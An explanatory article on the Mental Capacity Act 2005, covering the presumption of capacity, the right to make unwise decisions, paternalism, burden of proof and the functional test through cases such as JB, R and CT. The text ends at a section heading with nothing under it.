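# The presumption of capacity and the legal right to make unwise decisions

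## How the law decides whether an adult may decide

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it must be made. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (MCA) governs decisions by and for adults, and also covers most decisions of people aged 16 and 17. Under the Act, everyone starts with a presumption of capacity. An assessor who doubts it (a clinician, a social worker, a carer or a court) must look at how the person makes the decision, and may not infer incapacity merely because the choice is unwise. American and philosophical writers often call capacity "competence" or "decision-making capacity".

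Suppose a widow of 83 with early Alzheimer's disease lives alone in the house where she brought up her children. She has fallen twice on the stairs this winter, and a neighbour once found the gas on. Her son and her social worker want her to move into a care home. She refuses, telling them she would rather risk another fall than give up her garden and her own front door.

If she has capacity to decide where to live, the MCA gives nobody the power to move her, however dangerous her stairs are. Her son may argue with her and the council may offer a stairlift or an alarm pendant, but she may refuse. If she lacks capacity, other people will decide for her, and they must do so in her best interests. They might still conclude that she should stay, because her wishes count in that judgement. But with the proper legal authority, they could also move her even if she protests.

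Mental capacity is a person's ability to make a decision. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to have one's decisions recognised as valid in law. A person can have one without the other. A married woman in early Victorian England might understand a contract as well as her husband did, but the common law did not let her make most contracts in her own name. English law now makes an adult's legal capacity for a given decision depend on her mental capacity to make it. Critics who rely on the UN disability convention reject this link.

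### Outcome, status and function

The present law grew out of an inquiry by the Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform for England and Wales. The Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1991) compared three approaches to capacity from the existing literature.

Under the outcome approach, the assessor judges capacity by the content of the decision. A choice that conflicts with the assessor's values or with conventional wisdom is by definition incompetent. The widow's social worker thinks staying in the house is reckless, so under this approach the widow lacks capacity. A social worker who valued independence more would find that the same widow has capacity. If she had agreed to move, an assessor who favoured the move would have had no reason to doubt her capacity.

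Under the status approach, the assessor judges capacity by a category such as age, diagnosis or place of residence. The widow would lack capacity because she has Alzheimer's disease, and no one would need to speak to her to decide this. The Commission accepted that such rules are sometimes convenient, and gave the voting age as an example. Its example of a bad rule was the assertion that no patient on a long-stay geriatric ward can make a will.

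Under the functional approach, the assessor considers the person's own ability to make this decision and how she arrives at it. The assessor asks whether she understands in general terms what she is deciding and what is likely to follow, and whether she can communicate her choice. The widow could say "no" to moving whether or not she has capacity. She has capacity if she knows that she has fallen, accepts that she may fall again and lie for hours before anyone comes, has some idea of what the care home would be like, and still prefers the house. She probably lacks capacity if she has no memory of the falls, cannot hold on to the fact when her son tells her, and counts on her late husband to help her up.

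The Law Commission reported that the functional approach had by far the greatest informed support, and that English law already used it most often in theory. It criticised the other two approaches for taking too little account of personal values and weakening respect for individual rights, but it still used the information they rely on. Following an American presidential commission on medical ethics, it treated a diagnosis or a very odd decision as a reason to look more closely at a person's capacity, without settling the question.

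Unlike the other approaches, the functional approach also allows for the fact that ability varies with the task and the day. Someone may be able to choose what to eat and whether to see a friend but unable to manage the sale of a house. The old law handled this badly. Once the Court of Protection, which then dealt only with property and money, took over a person's affairs, the person lost the power to act for herself in all such matters, even those she could still manage.

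The Commission thought, however, that the outcome and status approaches were "probably applied frequently" in everyday work. It also described research from the United States and Australia suggesting that doctors apply a stricter test of capacity to patients who refuse a favourable treatment than to those who accept it. Adopting a functional test does not prevent this, because the assessor still has to decide how much understanding is enough.

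### From the inquiry to the Act

The Law Commission began its *Mental Incapacity* inquiry because English law then had no procedure by which another person, or even a court, could make a medical decision for an adult who was unable to make it. According to the inquiry's project page, the Law Society had pressed for reform since 1986, and in January 1989 *Re F*, a case about the sterilisation of a woman who could not consent, drew public attention to the problem.

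In its second paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making: A New Jurisdiction* (1993), the Commission argued against requiring a decision to be rational. A supporter of that requirement could cite a gambler who understands the odds perfectly well and foresees ruin. If no reasonable person could accept that consequence, perhaps the gambler lacks capacity in the ordinary sense of the word. The Commission replied that, in practice, nobody can separate a demand for rational reasoning from a demand for a rational result, because people weigh the same facts differently according to their own values. A rationality test would come to depend on the assessor's view of what was reasonable, and the Commission wanted to preserve a "right to be wrong".

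That argument is strong when the disagreement is about values, but weaker when someone's beliefs contradict each other, because an assessor can notice a contradiction without ranking anybody's preferences. The Commission did propose that people who understand the information should still count as lacking capacity if a mental disorder prevents them from making a "true choice" with it.

The Law Commission at first doubted that the law needed an express rule about unwise decisions. New Zealand had such a rule and the Scottish Law Commission had proposed one, but the Law Commission thought that a definition of capacity based on understanding already made assessors consider how a person decided rather than what they decided. It had changed its mind by its final report in 1995, which recommended an express rule.

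The MCA also kept one part of the status approach. A person lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works, causes the inability to decide. Respondents had objected that a medical label was unnecessary and stigmatising. The Commission answered that the requirement excludes people who manage badly out of eccentricity or lack of inclination, and that the functional test might not be enough on its own. An adult with no such impairment or disturbance therefore cannot lack capacity under the MCA, however poor her reasoning.

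Legislation took another decade. In June 1996 a minister told the Commons that the Government did not intend to legislate on the proposals in their current form (Hansard, 1996). Penny Letts, a policy consultant who advised the parliamentary committee that examined the later draft Bill, explained in *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (Letts, 2005) that the 2003 draft had no opening statement of principles, and that the committee pressed for one after seeing how useful the equivalent in Scotland's Act of 2000 had been. The committee thought that lawyers might work out the principles from the clauses, but that most of the people who would have to use the Act were not lawyers.

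### The five principles

Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* contains the result. In plain words:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that the person lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed.
3. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the person makes an unwise decision.
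4. Anyone who acts or decides for a person who lacks capacity must do so in that person's best interests.
5. Before acting or deciding, they must consider whether they could achieve the purpose in a way that restricts the person's rights and freedom less.

The widow's son therefore cannot start by assuming that his mother must prove she can make the decision. If she is muddled in the evenings, the social worker should visit in the morning, and should use simple words or pictures if those help. Her best interests become relevant only if she still cannot decide, and even then a carer who visits twice a day may be a less restrictive option than a care home.

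The rule on unwise decisions predates the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Letts traced the right to make them to an 1850 case, *Bird v Luckie*. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) state that a person with the necessary ability has "the right to make irrational or eccentric decisions". In the Supreme Court, Lord Stephens (2021) called the rule the principle of autonomy in *A Local Authority v JB*. He wrote that a person with capacity may choose unwisely and suffer the consequences, and can in that way learn from mistakes and become more independent.

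Denzil Lush, then Master of the Court of Protection, warned the parliamentary committee about people who seemed capable of making each unwise decision but had no overall grasp of where those decisions were taking them. A test that assesses decisions one at a time can miss this. Letts concluded that a series of unwise choices may justify a proper assessment, although a single one does not by itself show incapacity. The word "merely" in section 1 leaves room for such an assessment.

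### Mill, and two kinds of paternalism

The best-known philosophical defence of a right to choose badly is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason, though other people may advise the person, plead with them or keep their distance.

Mill based this view on consequences and expressly declined to appeal to an abstract right. He argued that an adult usually cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does and knows far more about her own circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for her. Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character by choosing, and that a society that chooses for them makes them duller.

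Mill made substantial exceptions to his principle. It did not cover children or anyone who still needed to be cared for by others, and he notoriously excluded whole societies that he considered backward. Nor would he enforce a contract by which someone sold himself into slavery, since that would use freedom to give up freedom. His most useful exception concerns a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible rather than certain, and the man knows the risk, the choice is his unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think.

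Later philosophers used cases like this to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are uninformed, involuntary or incompetent, while hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary and competent ones. It is soft paternalism to stop the man who has not heard that the bridge is unsafe, but hard paternalism to stop him after he has heard, thought it over and decided to cross anyway. The MCA permits the soft kind. Others may decide for the widow if she cannot weigh the risk of a fall, but not if she has weighed it and reached a different conclusion from her son.

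The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the strictest modern version of Mill's view. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) lists four ways Feinberg thought a person's self-determination could relate to her good. The two might always coincide. If they only usually coincide, then when they conflict her good might always take priority, her self-determination might always take priority, or someone might have to balance them. Feinberg at first held that self-determination always takes priority, however great the benefit of interfering. By the last volume of his work, in 1988, he had conceded that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for interference, though rarely a strong enough one.

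How far the law should protect a person's choices depends on why they deserve protection. If they deserve it only because she is usually the best judge of her own interests, the protection weakens wherever someone else plainly judges better. If self-determination matters in its own right, a better judge is still not entitled to decide for her. Mill's argument from consequences is closer to the first view, although he also valued choosing for oneself, and that value would remain even if a wiser adviser were available.

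Pope defended hard paternalism only when seven conditions all hold. The interference must protect the person from significant harm, be very likely to work, prevent more harm than it causes, and restrict no more than necessary. There must be no morally preferable alternative available that restricts autonomy less. The person must have either little autonomy at stake in the conduct or a large but irrational stake in it. There must also be strong evidence that the other six conditions are met. Few choices matter more to a person's autonomy than where she lives, so anyone who wanted to move a competent widow on Pope's terms would have to show that her attachment to her house was irrational. This is close to the test the Law Commission rejected.

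Pope also accused Feinberg of stretching soft paternalism to cover interference that was really hard paternalism. The same thing can happen in capacity law, where an assessor who cannot override a competent refusal can sometimes reach the same result by raising the standard of competence.

### Other legal systems, and decisions outside the Act

Functional tests are now common elsewhere. Under Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since 2023, capacity depends on whether a person can understand the nature and consequences of a decision when they make it, in the light of the available choices. The Act has its own rule on unwise decisions and does not require a diagnosis. US law varies by state. California's Probate Code starts from a rebuttable presumption of capacity and directs courts to base findings of incapacity on evidence of a deficit in mental function rather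 than on a diagnosis. In 2014 the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) proposed that assessors consider a person's decision-making ability, not "the outcome of the decision they want to make".

Some older statutes came closer to the outcome approach. The Law Commission noted that Alberta's 1976 statute and Victoria's 1986 statute both tested whether a person could make "reasonable" judgements. New Zealand's 1988 Act tested understanding and foresight instead, and protected choices that a person of ordinary prudence would not make.

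Even when a person lacks capacity, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 (MCA) does not let anyone else consent for them to marriage, civil partnership, sexual relations or the placing of a child for adoption, or vote on their behalf. When doctors treat mental disorder under the compulsory powers of the Mental Health Act 1983, that Act's rules apply instead.

These exclusions stop anyone else from making intimate and civic choices for a person, but they can also mean that the choice cannot be made at all. Lord Stephens explained this in the case of JB, a 38-year-old man who wanted a sexual relationship but did not understand that a partner must consent throughout. If JB lacked capacity to decide to engage in sexual relations, he could not have them, because no one else could lawfully make that decision for him.

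## The presumption of capacity and the burden of proof

A finding of incapacity can let other people choose where someone lives or, as in JB's case, rule out a choice altogether. English law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants that finding. The 83-year-old widow's son or the council would have to prove that she cannot decide where to live, and if the evidence on each side is equally strong, the decision remains hers.

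### Who must prove what

The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. In its handbook, the Legal Action Group explains that a person is presumed to have capacity until someone establishes that she more likely than not lacks it.

This standard is easier to meet than it may sound. A judge who thinks it only slightly more likely than not that the widow lacks capacity must find that she lacks it, and the widow then loses the right to make the decision as completely as if nobody had any doubt. *Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2024) notes that the MCA treats capacity as a yes-or-no fact about a particular person, time and decision, even though understanding and memory vary by degree. Once both sides have called their evidence, the presumption decides the case only if that evidence is evenly balanced. It matters more before anyone has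 gathered evidence, because it stops a nurse or an official from asking an old woman to prove her capacity before they will listen to her.

Outside court, the person who wants to act often also judges the evidence. As Letts pointed out in *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a carer providing everyday care or treatment needs only a reasonable belief that someone lacks capacity, after taking reasonable steps to find out. A care worker can therefore help a confused man to wash without applying to a judge, but many findings of incapacity are never reviewed by anyone independent.

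Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the evidence must concern the person's ability to make the particular decision "at the material time". If a doctor found in January that the widow was too delirious from an infection to decide whether to leave hospital, that would not settle whether she could decide in March where to live. Under the same section, a person's age or appearance is not enough on its own to establish incapacity, and neither is a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about their capacity.

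Letts explained that, before the Act, common law judges presumed that an adult had full legal capacity and generally put the burden of proof on whoever disputed it. The Law Commission recommended that the new statute restate both the presumption and the civil standard of proof, because it wanted a single comprehensive set of rules. Scotland's Act of 2000 left the presumption to the common law.

The presumption's effect is clearest in medicine. *A Value-Neutral Understanding of Capacity* corrects the usual phrase "people with capacity" to people who have not been found to lack it. They may refuse any treatment, even if the refusal will kill them, and a doctor who treats them anyway commits battery. Patients have this protection even if they have never been assessed.

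### When doubt calls for an assessment

Some professionals have treated the presumption as a reason not to ask about capacity. The Court of Appeal dealt with this in *TDB v London Borough of Haringey* (2026). Local Government Lawyer reports that the claimant was a young man with autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and a personality disorder. In December 2024 Haringey Council assessed his needs under the Care Act 2014, which governs councils' duties to adults who need care and support, but did not assess his capacity. A High Court judge saw no cause for concern about his capacity and held that the presumption entitled the council to go ahead.

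The Court of Appeal disagreed. *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) quotes Lord Justice Baker's conclusion that whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a suitably qualified professional must assess it before the council completes the Care Act assessment. He reasoned that a council has to consider how much control a person has over daily life, and cannot do so without knowing which decisions the person can make. A council must also respect an adult's refusal of a needs assessment, but only if the adult has capacity to refuse.

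Baker accepted that his ruling might mean more work and some extra cost for councils. But he thought assessing capacity would make their assessments of need more accurate, and he called the evidence of poor practice provided by the mental health charity Mind "concerning". The case was about the Care Act, though the same reasoning applies to other professionals whose duties depend on what a person can decide.

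A reason to doubt capacity should concern this person and this decision. In the widow's case, leaving the gas on would be reason enough, as would being unable to recall her falls a few minutes after discussing them. Her Alzheimer's disease is a reason to look more closely, but does not by itself prove that she lacks capacity. Her wish to stay in a home she loves is not unusual. Care England's *What is the presumption of capacity?* advises care staff to be clear about which decision the person faces, and to record why they think the person cannot make it when it needs to be made. A general feeling that the widow is "not coping" would not satisfy this advice.

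### Helping the person to decide

The duty to take "all practicable steps" to help was originally weaker. The Law Commission first proposed only "reasonable attempts" to understand people who had difficulty communicating. Respondents wanted "strenuous steps", and help for people with other kinds of difficulty too.

Letts listed the minimum steps from the draft guidance that accompanied the Bill. The assessor should choose a place where the person is comfortable and a time when she is most alert. If she is likely to improve and the decision can wait, the assessor should wait. Doctors should treat any illness that is affecting her capacity. A speech therapist, an interpreter or a relative may help, although a relative's presence can also be intrusive.

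The widow's son could help because he knows how to explain things to her, but he also wants her to move. The guideline body NICE warns that supporting a person's decision does not involve trying to persuade or coerce them into a particular choice. The social worker might sensibly see the widow once with her son and once without him.

Patient explanation can make a large difference. In Parallel Parliament's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2015), Lord Hardie, who chaired a House of Lords committee on the Act, described a young man with severe learning disabilities who had voted in every election open to him. He had done so because his mother or his carer explained the candidates to him in small stages. A stranger who handed him a ballot paper without this help might have concluded that he could not choose.

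A challenge to capacity fails if the person was not given this help, because the challenger has to show that help did not work. A social worker who has met the widow only in the evenings, when she is muddled, has not ruled out that she could decide in the morning. The word "practicable" limits the duty. Nobody can help an unconscious patient to decide, and doctors in an emergency cannot wait until a patient is better able to decide.

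An assessor must also raise the relevant facts. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* reports a 2026 case about a 27-year-old autistic woman with a history of psychiatric detention, prison and exploitation. An experienced psychiatrist assessed her without exploring one consequence, the loss of her placement. The Court of Protection held that this omission was enough to undermine his assessment, although no other expert had contradicted him.

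### Why accurate assessors can still be wrong half the time

Suppose an assessor examines 1,000 adults, 100 of whom lack capacity for the decision in question. The assessor correctly judges 90% of those who lack capacity and 90% of those who have it.

| | Assessor finds incapacity | Assessor finds capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks capacity | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Has capacity | 90 | 810 | 900 |
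| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the assessor's 180 findings of incapacity are wrong. People with capacity outnumber those without it nine to one, so wrongly finding that 10% of the first group lack capacity produces as many findings as correctly identifying 90% of the second.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the assessment, the odds that a given adult lacks capacity are 1 to 9. The assessor is nine times as likely to find incapacity in someone who lacks capacity (90%) as in someone who has it (10%), so a finding of incapacity raises the odds to 1 to 1 (1/9 × 9). On this evidence alone, a court could not say that incapacity was more likely than not, and the presumption would stand.

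The result changes if the assessor sees only people whose capacity someone has good reason to doubt. Among 200 such people, half of whom lack capacity, the same assessor would make 90 correct findings of incapacity and 10 wrong ones. This is a practical argument for requiring a reason before assessing anyone, and for asking what other evidence supports an assessor's opinion.

This argument only partly justifies the presumption. On a hospital ward where 600 of 1,000 patients lacked capacity, the assessor would make 540 correct findings of incapacity and only 40 wrong ones, while 60 of the 420 findings of capacity would be wrong. The law still presumes that each patient there has capacity. The presumption determines who must bring evidence and does not estimate how common incapacity is. Part of its justification must be that taking a decision away from someone who could have made it is a serious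 wrong in itself.

The table also shows the number of mistakes but not how much harm they do. The 10 people whom the assessor wrongly leaves to decide might come to more harm than the 90 whom the assessor wrongly overrides. And the 90% figure is invented. To measure the real figure, researchers would need an independent way of knowing who had capacity.

### The House of Lords review of 2014

Lord Hardie's committee examined whether the Act was working as Parliament had intended. It questioned 61 witnesses and received more than 200 written submissions. In its March 2014 report, the committee praised the Act but condemned how professionals were applying it. According to UK Parliament's *The Mental Capacity Act is failing, says Lords* (2014), the main finding was that social workers, healthcare professionals and others did not know about the Act and were failing to implement it.

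The committee heard that some staff wrongly assumed that elderly people and people with learning disabilities lacked capacity until someone proved otherwise, while others assumed capacity when they should have looked into it. Hardie told the Lords that vulnerable adults had remained at risk of harm after breaking off contact with services, and that the professionals involved had cited the presumption of capacity "as if they were helpless to intervene".

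Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The House of Lords Report 2* reproduces the committee's conclusions that some professionals had struggled to understand the presumption of capacity, and that there was evidence others had "deliberately misappropriated" it to avoid taking responsibility for a vulnerable adult. *Good Act, Poor Implementation*, by the committee's specialist adviser Peter Bartlett (2014), describes how providers sometimes excused poor care, or no care, on the highly doubtful basis that the person had capacity and had agreed to it. This was most evident where the person's choice saved or made the provider money.

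The committee also looked at what led staff to assess people's capacity. In healthcare it was often a refusal of treatment, which Hardie found "particularly disconcerting". A patient who lacks capacity but agrees with the doctors may then be treated without anyone asking whether the treatment is in her best interests. The outcome approach can return in this way even if every assessor applies the functional test correctly, because patients who agree with their doctors are not assessed.

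This evidence shows that both kinds of failure occurred, but not how often. It came largely from people and organisations who chose to write in, and the committee complained that nobody was monitoring the Act systematically. The committee heard a lot about health and social care and very little about banks or the police.

The committee's main remedy was a single independent body to oversee the Act. The Government declined and proposed a National Mental Capacity Forum instead. Hardie dismissed the forum as "a talking shop" with no power to drive change.

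### Self-neglect: respect or abandonment

The most troubling later examples concern self-neglect, where people fail to look after their health, hygiene or homes to a dangerous degree. Miles and Lariviere (2022) explain that the council must commission a Safeguarding Adults Review when an adult with care needs has suffered serious abuse or neglect and there is concern about how agencies worked together.

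Open Justice Court of Protection's *An awful state* (2024) discusses such a case in Devon, where staff had relied too heavily on assumptions of capacity and on the idea of a "lifestyle choice". It describes the problem as national. One of its examples of what staff commonly say is that a person will not take part in an assessment, "so the presumption of capacity applies". But a man who will not open his door to a social worker has given no evidence about his capacity either way, so any good reason to doubt it before the visit still stands.

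*'They don't want them to have capacity'*, a study of how agencies in England use the Act with adults who self-neglect, also cites 2020 research that found safeguarding reviews consistently criticised decisions about capacity. Local Government Lawyer's *Self-neglect and capacity* reports that reviews often find that the Act's principles were misapplied. Councils commission these reviews only when something has gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how many people the presumption has protected from unwanted interference.

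The people the presumption protects are harder to count, because a woman who stays in her own home without having to prove her capacity does not become a case. The presumption also protects everyone. The National Mental Capacity Forum's annual report, published by the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE, 2024), points out that any of us can lose capacity, whether temporarily, progressively or permanently.

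Defenders of the presumption can fairly reply that neglect results from misreading it. A social worker who presumes that a man has capacity may still visit again, offer to have his kitchen cleaned, and assess him if he does not seem to understand that the rats are a danger. The reply is correct in law, and *TDB* supports it. In practice, though, leaving someone alone is usually the easiest option for a service short of staff, and the presumption lets staff describe it as respect.

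Reversing the presumption would be a poor remedy, however. The burden would fall first on the elderly and disabled people whom staff already underestimated, according to the committee's evidence. Clearer instructions about when to assess capacity, and what help to offer in the meantime, would address the neglect without making everyone else prove their capacity.

### The Code of Practice

Those instructions ought to be in the Code of Practice, which professionals must take into account when they work with people who lack capacity. The main Code dates from 2007. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the Government has never updated it, and it is out of date in significant ways.

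In March 2022, the Government consulted on a draft revision of the Code, which also covered the Liberty Protection Safeguards, a planned new system for authorising care that deprives people of their liberty. Newham Council's *Mental capacity and deprivation of liberty safeguards* records that in April 2023 the Government postponed the safeguards beyond the life of that Parliament and did not take the draft Code forward.

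In October 2025 the present Government announced a new consultation on the safeguards and said the responses would inform a final Code. In a written answer that November, headed *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the justice minister Baroness Levitt said the consultation would take place in 2026. The announcement did not make clear how much of the Code would be revised or when the revision would appear.

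The 2007 Code remains in use. In September 2026 Lord Justice Baker told councils to comply with it, citing specific paragraphs on assessment. In *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out*, the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy lists no replacement among the highlights. Professionals should depart from the Code where later judgments have superseded it, so they need to know those judgments. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers publish an unofficial guide to its most obviously outdated passages.

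## The functional test, step by step

An assessor with good reason to doubt someone's capacity must apply sections 2 and 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Section 2 links the inability to decide to an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, and section 3 defines that inability. In *A Local Authority v JB*, Lord Stephens held that the two sections contain a single test, and that a court must first settle whether the person can make the decision and, if not, why.

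Mr Justice MacDonald later divided the work into four questions, in a 2023 case about a pregnant prisoner known as R. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* reproduces them. In plain words:

1. What exactly is the decision?
2. What information is relevant to it?
3. Can the person understand, retain, and use or weigh that information, and communicate a decision?
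4. If not, is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain the cause?

Anyone who can do everything in the third question has capacity, whatever their diagnosis, and the assessor never reaches the fourth.

### JB's case

JB lived in supported accommodation with two other people. He had had severe epilepsy since he was two, with up to 180 major seizures in some months, and the epilepsy had probably damaged his brain. In 2011 an assessment found that he had Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. He made jewellery and driftwood mirrors, and his support workers found him likeable.

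He told Dr Susan Thrift, a clinical psychologist, that finding a sexual partner was his "number one priority". A ballroom dancing club had banned him after women complained that he touched them inappropriately. Records described him seeking out especially vulnerable women. In 2016 the police investigated one incident but did not prosecute. By the time of the case, a member of staff supervised him whenever he went out.

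JB understood how sex works, that it can cause pregnancy or pass on disease, and what contraception does. He knew he could refuse. But he told Thrift that a woman who had agreed to sex could not change her mind once it had started, and he was visibly shaken by the idea that she could. He expected an unwilling partner to make her objection obvious, although he also said he could not read women's signals. Thrift thought there was a high risk that he would commit a sexual assault if he went into the community without support. A second psychologist rated the risk as moderate.

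JB's council and his legal representative agreed that he lacked capacity to decide about several matters, including his care and his contact with other people, but disagreed about whether he had capacity to decide to have sex. In 2019 Mrs Justice Roberts held that he did, because a partner's consent was not part of the information he had to understand. The Court of Appeal reversed her decision in 2020, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal in November 2021. It held that anyone deciding whether to have sex must be able to understand that the other person has to be able to consent, and has to consent before and throughout.

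On the available information, Stephens thought that JB's autism made him unable to decide. But the first hearing had not fully examined this part of JB's understanding, so Stephens made no final declaration and sent the case back to Roberts. Meanwhile, the council had hired a psychologist to teach JB about consent. JB attended every session and was reportedly making good progress with the first stage, so he might one day gain capacity.

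### Defining the decision

At the hearing before Roberts, both sides described the decision as whether to "consent to" sexual relations. People consent to what someone else proposes, so that wording puts the focus on JB's own power to say yes or no, which he understood. The Court of Appeal changed the wording to "engage in" sexual relations because JB wanted to make the approach himself. This made it hard to leave out the other person's agreement. JB's understanding was the same in all three courts, so the new wording did much to change the result.

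The decision can be worded too broadly. R, the pregnant prisoner, was carrying a baby that was growing poorly, and her doctors considered a planned caesarean the only safe course. The Official Solicitor, who represents people who cannot conduct their own court cases, described R's decision as a choice between natural birth and early delivery, by induction or by caesarean. MacDonald thought this too broad. In his view, R had to decide whether to have the operation her doctors were offering, and the alternatives were part of the information she needed. His approach suits the way hospitals work, but it also builds the decision around the doctors' preferred option and leaves the patient to accept or refuse it.

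For the 83-year-old widow, "Can she decide where to live?" is too vague to assess. It is better to ask whether she can choose between the options she actually has, such as staying in her house with a carer visiting twice a day or moving to a particular care home. If her son asks only whether she will move to the home, he may never find out what she thinks about the carer.

Assessments of capacity to decide about sex usually cover sex in general, because assessing someone for each possible partner would be impractical and very intrusive. Stephens allowed exceptions, such as when a wife develops dementia after a long marriage. The decision may then be only about sex with her husband, and she may not need to understand the risk of infection from a stranger. Capacity can therefore be easier to establish when the decision is about a specific person.

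### Choosing the relevant information

Under section 3, relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. In R's case, MacDonald identified this information by imagining what an ordinary member of the public would ask if offered a caesarean. Such a person would want to know why the doctors recommended it, what the alternatives were, what would happen during it, whether it was safe for her and the baby, how long recovery would take, and what might happen if she refused.

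JB's barrister argued that the list should cover only consequences for JB, because Parliament passed the Act to protect him and left the protection of other people to the criminal law. Stephens rejected this because section 3 contains no such limit and the court must respect other people's human rights as well as JB's. The list therefore included harm to the women he might assault and the prison sentence he might receive.

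This reasoning is risky because a court that wants to protect the public could lengthen the list of things a disabled man has to understand. The nature of the decision is a firmer basis for the ruling. A man who does not know that his partner may stop at any time has misunderstood what he is choosing, even if he never harms anyone.

In *CT (Capacity), Re*, Mrs Justice Theis (2025) dealt with a list of relevant information that was too demanding. CT was a man in his fifties who had suffered a head injury at 12 and had spent long periods living on the street. The first judge had to decide whether CT had the capacity to choose between staying in hospital and leaving. He added the fact that CT had mental impairments that affected his decisions to a list that already had thirteen items, then found that CT could not weigh this fact because of those same impairments. Theis called this approach circular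 and allowed the appeal, because the approach risked making incapacity inevitable for anyone with a mental impairment.

Theis also confirmed that the person does not have to identify the relevant information herself. If nobody has told the widow that the care home does not allow dogs, her failure to mention her dog is no evidence about her capacity.

### The ordinary adult as the benchmark

In paragraph 75 of his judgment, Stephens said that an assessor may not require a person whose capacity is in doubt to foresee more consequences than people of full capacity do, because this "would derogate from personal autonomy". He applied the same limit to reasoning in paragraph 77, so an assessor may not demand a more refined analysis than people of full capacity typically carry out.

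39 Essex Chambers' *IM v LM & Others* (2014) summarises the earlier Court of Appeal case on which both paragraphs draw. LM was a 41-year-old mother of three with memory problems after a brain injury. A psychiatrist thought she lacked capacity to consent to sex because she could not weigh the risks of pregnancy and infection. The trial judge disagreed. She had a basic understanding of contraception and disease. She was weak at working out what a pregnancy would mean for her, but he thought this called for help and advice. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision, observing that people of full capacity make such choices more by instinct and emotion than by analysis.

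The assessor must therefore compare the person's reasoning with that of ordinary adults, even if she is cleverer or more cautious than most people. The widow does not have to make a spreadsheet comparing the chance of a broken hip at home with the chance of an infection in the care home, even if her son has made one, because few people choose a home that way.

The same idea appears outside cases about sex. MacDonald expected R to have only the broad, general understanding expected of the population at large. He thought nobody could be required to consider every piece of information, since people do not normally break a decision into parts before making it.

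JB's barrister used the benchmark to argue that if ordinary people decide about sex by instinct, it was discriminatory to require JB to analyse a partner's consent. He also pointed out that a guide for criminal judges lists eight ways of proving that consent was absent. Stephens agreed that JB did not need to know the finer points of criminal law, but he endorsed the Court of Appeal's statement that everyone having sex "must think about" whether the other person is consenting. The benchmark therefore depends partly on what ordinary adults ought to consider, so evidence that many men give consent little thought would not have helped JB.

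Judges also decide for themselves what ordinary adults do. Stephens cited earlier judgments and "ordinary human experience", but no research into how people make these choices. The benchmark can also produce odd results where most people decide quickly. 39 Essex Chambers remarked that the law seemed to set a higher bar for going to the cinema with someone than for having sex with them, and suggested that the answer might be to lower the bar for the cinema. Stephens added that understanding matters more when a decision could have grave consequences, which raises the question of whether the test should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

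### Understanding, retaining, weighing and communicating

Failing at any one of these is enough for a person to count as unable to decide.

**Understanding.** A person understands the information if she can follow an explanation suited to her. Repeating the right words is not enough, so an assessor who stops at the first correct answer may miss a lack of understanding. In *TW v Middlesbrough Council* (Gollop, 2023), Katie Gollop KC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, described a deaf man she called Tony, who had repeatedly looked at images of child sexual abuse online. He had learned words such as "court" and "prison", and could say that looking at the images was wrong, but he did not understand what the words meant in practice or how the images harmed children.

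To **retain** the information, the person needs to keep it in mind only long enough to decide. If the widow can remember her falls through a half-hour conversation and give her answer, it does not matter if she has forgotten the conversation by supper. R could tell a doctor that a caesarean meant cutting open her tummy to deliver the baby, but MacDonald found that she lost the information before she could weigh it. A psychiatrist suggested that, because of past trauma, R might at times be choosing not to retain it. This is difficult for a test of ability, because someone who chooses not to think about an operation may still be able to.

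**Using or weighing.** A person can understand the facts and still be unable to use them to make the decision. A man with a severe fear of needles may explain why he needs an injection, then panic so badly when the nurse arrives that he can't take those reasons into account. Assessors find it hard to distinguish this inability from giving a fact little weight, which people are entitled to do because of their values. For example, a widow who says that her garden is worth the risk of a fall has weighed that risk.

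**Communicating.** A person can communicate their decision by speech, sign language or any other method. Someone who is paralysed but can blink for yes and no passes this stage. When communication fails, the problem may be that the assessor doesn't understand the person's method. Tony used British Sign Language, some Makaton (a simpler system of signs) and signs he had invented himself, and he communicated best with people fluent in British Sign Language, such as his expert psychologist.

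Brief records make all of this hard to check. The notes of R's assessments were so short that MacDonald struggled to work out what anyone had told her. He asked for a careful, concise account of the decision, the relevant information, how the assessor explained it and what happened. He did not want busy staff to write long reports.

### Whether an impairment is the cause

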